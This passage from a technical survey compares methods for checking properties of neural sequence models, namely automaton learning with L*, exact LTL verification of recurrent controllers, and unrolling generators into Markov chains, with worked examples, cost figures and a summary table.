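The property can be anything a program can test on one word. It could require brackets to balance to any depth, which no finite automaton can express. It could also be another network, so two networks can be compared by learning the set of words on which they disagree.

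When L* proposes an automaton, the program draws random words and compares the automaton's answers with the true ones. If they agree on the whole sample, the total probability of all words on which they differ is below a threshold ε, with a stated risk that this conclusion is wrong. This limits both the violations that the automaton misses and the harmless words that it wrongly includes. If the automaton accepts no words, the violation rate itself is below ε, with the same risk of error.

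L* might keep adding states forever, so Mayr and colleagues set a maximum. When the algorithm reaches it, the last automaton may still disagree with the network on some of the sampled words. The program can then give only a weaker bound, calculated from the number of disagreements.

This method doesn't make the first rare violation much easier to find. L* begins with a few very short words, and if none is a violation, it proposes an empty automaton. The program then tests this automaton on random words, which is the same as plain sampling. The method helps after the first violation, when L* tries related words and maps where the network fails.

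One of their networks classified log files from a data-storage system as normal or anomalous. On 33,600 test logs, it never labelled an anomalous log as normal. The method still found logs that the network classified as normal despite containing message types absent from its training data, which consisted only of normal logs. The learned automaton showed that the network could miss these messages among the first two entries, probably because it had too little context there to recognise them.

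Another network imitated a car's cruise control software. Mayr and colleagues extracted complete automata from it. Some of them violated the property, but the network rejected every counterexample from these automata. Learning the violating set directly gave an empty automaton every time.

### Proving a property for every run

Exact methods treat the network as a system of equations and look for a solution that violates the property. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) do this for recurrent networks that control agents in a simulated environment. Their method accepts any formula of linear temporal logic. It works on piecewise-linear systems, which include networks with ReLU activations, and approximates other functions with straight segments.

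The program first carries an upper and a lower limit for each variable from one step to the next. This is fast, but the limits can be far too wide. In an example by Hosseini and colleagues, a small network reads two numbers between 0 and 1 at each step. The calculated upper limit on its output is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, although the true output is always 0. The limits grow because the calculation does not account for how the variables depend on one another.

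If the limits don't settle the question, the program writes exact inequalities for every step and gives them to a solver. Each ReLU adds a yes-or-no choice about whether its input is positive, and the solver may have to try many combinations. The limits from the first stage settle some of these choices in advance.

In principle, this exact procedure always gives an answer for a property with a deadline. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every case when the property has no deadline. For such properties, their program looks for an inductive invariant to prove that something always holds, or for a lasso to show that something may never happen.

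The lasso search, as published, can report a lasso that doesn't exist. It compares the set of states reachable at one time with the set reachable at another, and reports a lasso if they overlap. But the overlap could come from two different runs. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 or 1 and rises by 1 at each step. It never repeats a value, but the run that starts at 1 and the run that starts at 0 are both at 1 at some point, one step apart. To avoid this error, the search has to check that a single run visits the same state twice.

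The networks in the experiments were small. One had two recurrent layers of 32 units and controlled a simulated moon lander. The property being checked was that the lander's tilt would be below a limit after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Hosseini and colleagues | Previous best method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds or less | 6–7 seconds |
| 5 | 50–56 seconds | 78–84 seconds |
| 10 | 396–553 seconds | 1,392–2,241 seconds |

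Hosseini and colleagues describe the improvement at larger numbers of steps as around tenfold, but from four steps onwards it was about 1.3 to 4 times. Going from five steps to ten multiplied their running time by 8 to 11. If the running time kept growing at this rate, 20 steps would take between 7 and 19 hours, and a text of 200 characters would take too long to check.

Proving that a property always holds can be much faster if a simple invariant exists. Hosseini and colleagues proved in 5 to 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 units, which balances a pole on a cart, always keeps the pole within a given angle. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks reached the 10,000-second limit without an answer.

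A completed proof covers every run the model allows, including those a sampler would almost never draw. But if the proof fails, it gives no violation rate, because the environment's open choices have no assigned probabilities.

### Unrolling a generator into a Markov chain

A program can also calculate the probability of a text generator's output without sampling. It can't do this for every possible output, but in some applications a few outputs have nearly all the probability. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) build a Markov chain from these likely outputs and check it exactly.

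For a given input, the program starts with an empty output and branches on every next token with a probability of at least 0.5%. It cuts off any branch whose total probability falls below one in 10,000, or whose output reaches 20 tokens without ending. It adds the probability of everything it leaves out to a total, U. PRISM then calculates D, the total probability of the remaining outputs that have the property of interest. The true probability that the network's output has the property must be between D and D + U.

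For example, suppose the program explores complete outputs that make up 93% of a generator's total probability, and finds that outputs with a total probability of 3% violate the property. The remaining 7% could all satisfy the property or all violate it, so the true violation rate is between 3% and 10%. This range has no risk δ of being wrong, because it involves no sampling.

Spieker and colleagues first applied the method to a small transformer that plans how to manufacture machine parts and has a vocabulary of 53 tokens. They trained eight versions of the model on different shares of the data and built a chain for every part in each version's test set, 37,554 chains in all. Each chain took less than a second.

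| Share of the data used for training | Average number of states | Average probability cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 934 | 86% |
| 5% | 55 | 37% |
| 10% | 16 | 16% |
| 30% | 16 | 5.1% |
| 70% | 18 | 2.6% |

One property required each plan to shape the part before refining it and to refine it before finishing the surface. At training shares of 10% and above, none of the remaining outputs broke this rule. But as Spieker and colleagues point out, zero violations in the chain doesn't prove that the model has none. At a training share of 10%, this result only limits the average violation rate to 16%, and even at 70% the limit is 2.6%. Plain sampling could give a tighter limit with few runs, since 299 runs without a violation rule out a rate of 1% at a 5% risk of error.

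The program can also return to the most important branches it cut off and follow them further. After five rounds on a sample of inputs, the median probability cut off fell from 4.8% to 3.5% for the model trained on 30% of the data. For the model trained on 1%, it fell only from 92.9% to 91.9%, because the probability was spread over very many unlikely outputs.

The second test used a transformer that writes chemical formulas as text, with 87 million parameters and about 2,700 tokens. Its chains averaged 13,150 states, and the largest had 37,397. Building a chain took about eight minutes on average on a laptop-class computer, and checking it took another 43 seconds.

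For the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, complete outputs in the chains accounted for 24.8% of the probability, and valid molecules accounted for 8.4%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that invalid molecules made up roughly 66% of the probability of complete outputs. That percentage covers only the quarter of the probability that the program followed to the end, and it could be quite different for everything the model writes.

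The method should also work on a recurrent predictor, though Spieker and colleagues tested only transformers. It is a poor fit for free-running text, because if a typical character has a probability of one in three, the probability of a typical text falls below the limit of one in 10,000 after nine characters. It suits short outputs with few plausible choices much better.

An engineer could also combine unrolling with sampling. Suppose the program has cut off 2.6% of the probability and found no violations in the rest. It can then draw runs only from the branches it cut off, choosing each in proportion to its probability. If 299 such runs are clean, they rule out a violation rate above 1% within those branches at a 5% risk, and therefore an overall rate above 0.026%. Plain sampling would need about 11,500 clean runs to rule out the same rate.

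### The methods side by side

| Method | What it returns | Access it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | A rate, and separate failures | The ability to run the network | About 100/q runs for a 10% error |
| Importance sampling | A rate, and separate failures | The probability of each run under both distributions, and some idea of how the network fails | About 650 runs in the bracket example, instead of 2.85 million |
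| Importance splitting | A rate, and separate failures | The ability to save and restart hidden states, and a measure of progress towards a violation | About 19,200 short runs in the bracket example |
| Property-directed verification | One short failure, often extended to a family, or a statistical limit on the rate | The network's yes-or-no answers to chosen words, and a specification automaton | 21 seconds and 28,318 words on average in Khmelnitsky and colleagues' main test |
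| Learning the set of violations | An approximate automaton for all the failures, and a limit on the probability of what it gets wrong | Yes-or-no answers from the network and from a test of the property | About as much as plain sampling before the first violation, plus the cost of learning |
| Solving exact equations | A proof for every run, or one failure, or no answer | The network's weights, and a piecewise-linear model of the network and its environment | 7 to 9 minutes for 64 units and 10 steps, and sometimes more than 10,000 seconds |
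| Unrolling into a Markov chain | A certain range for the rate, and the most probable failure found | The network's probabilities for every next symbol | Less than a second per input for about 16 states, and about nine minutes for 13,150 |
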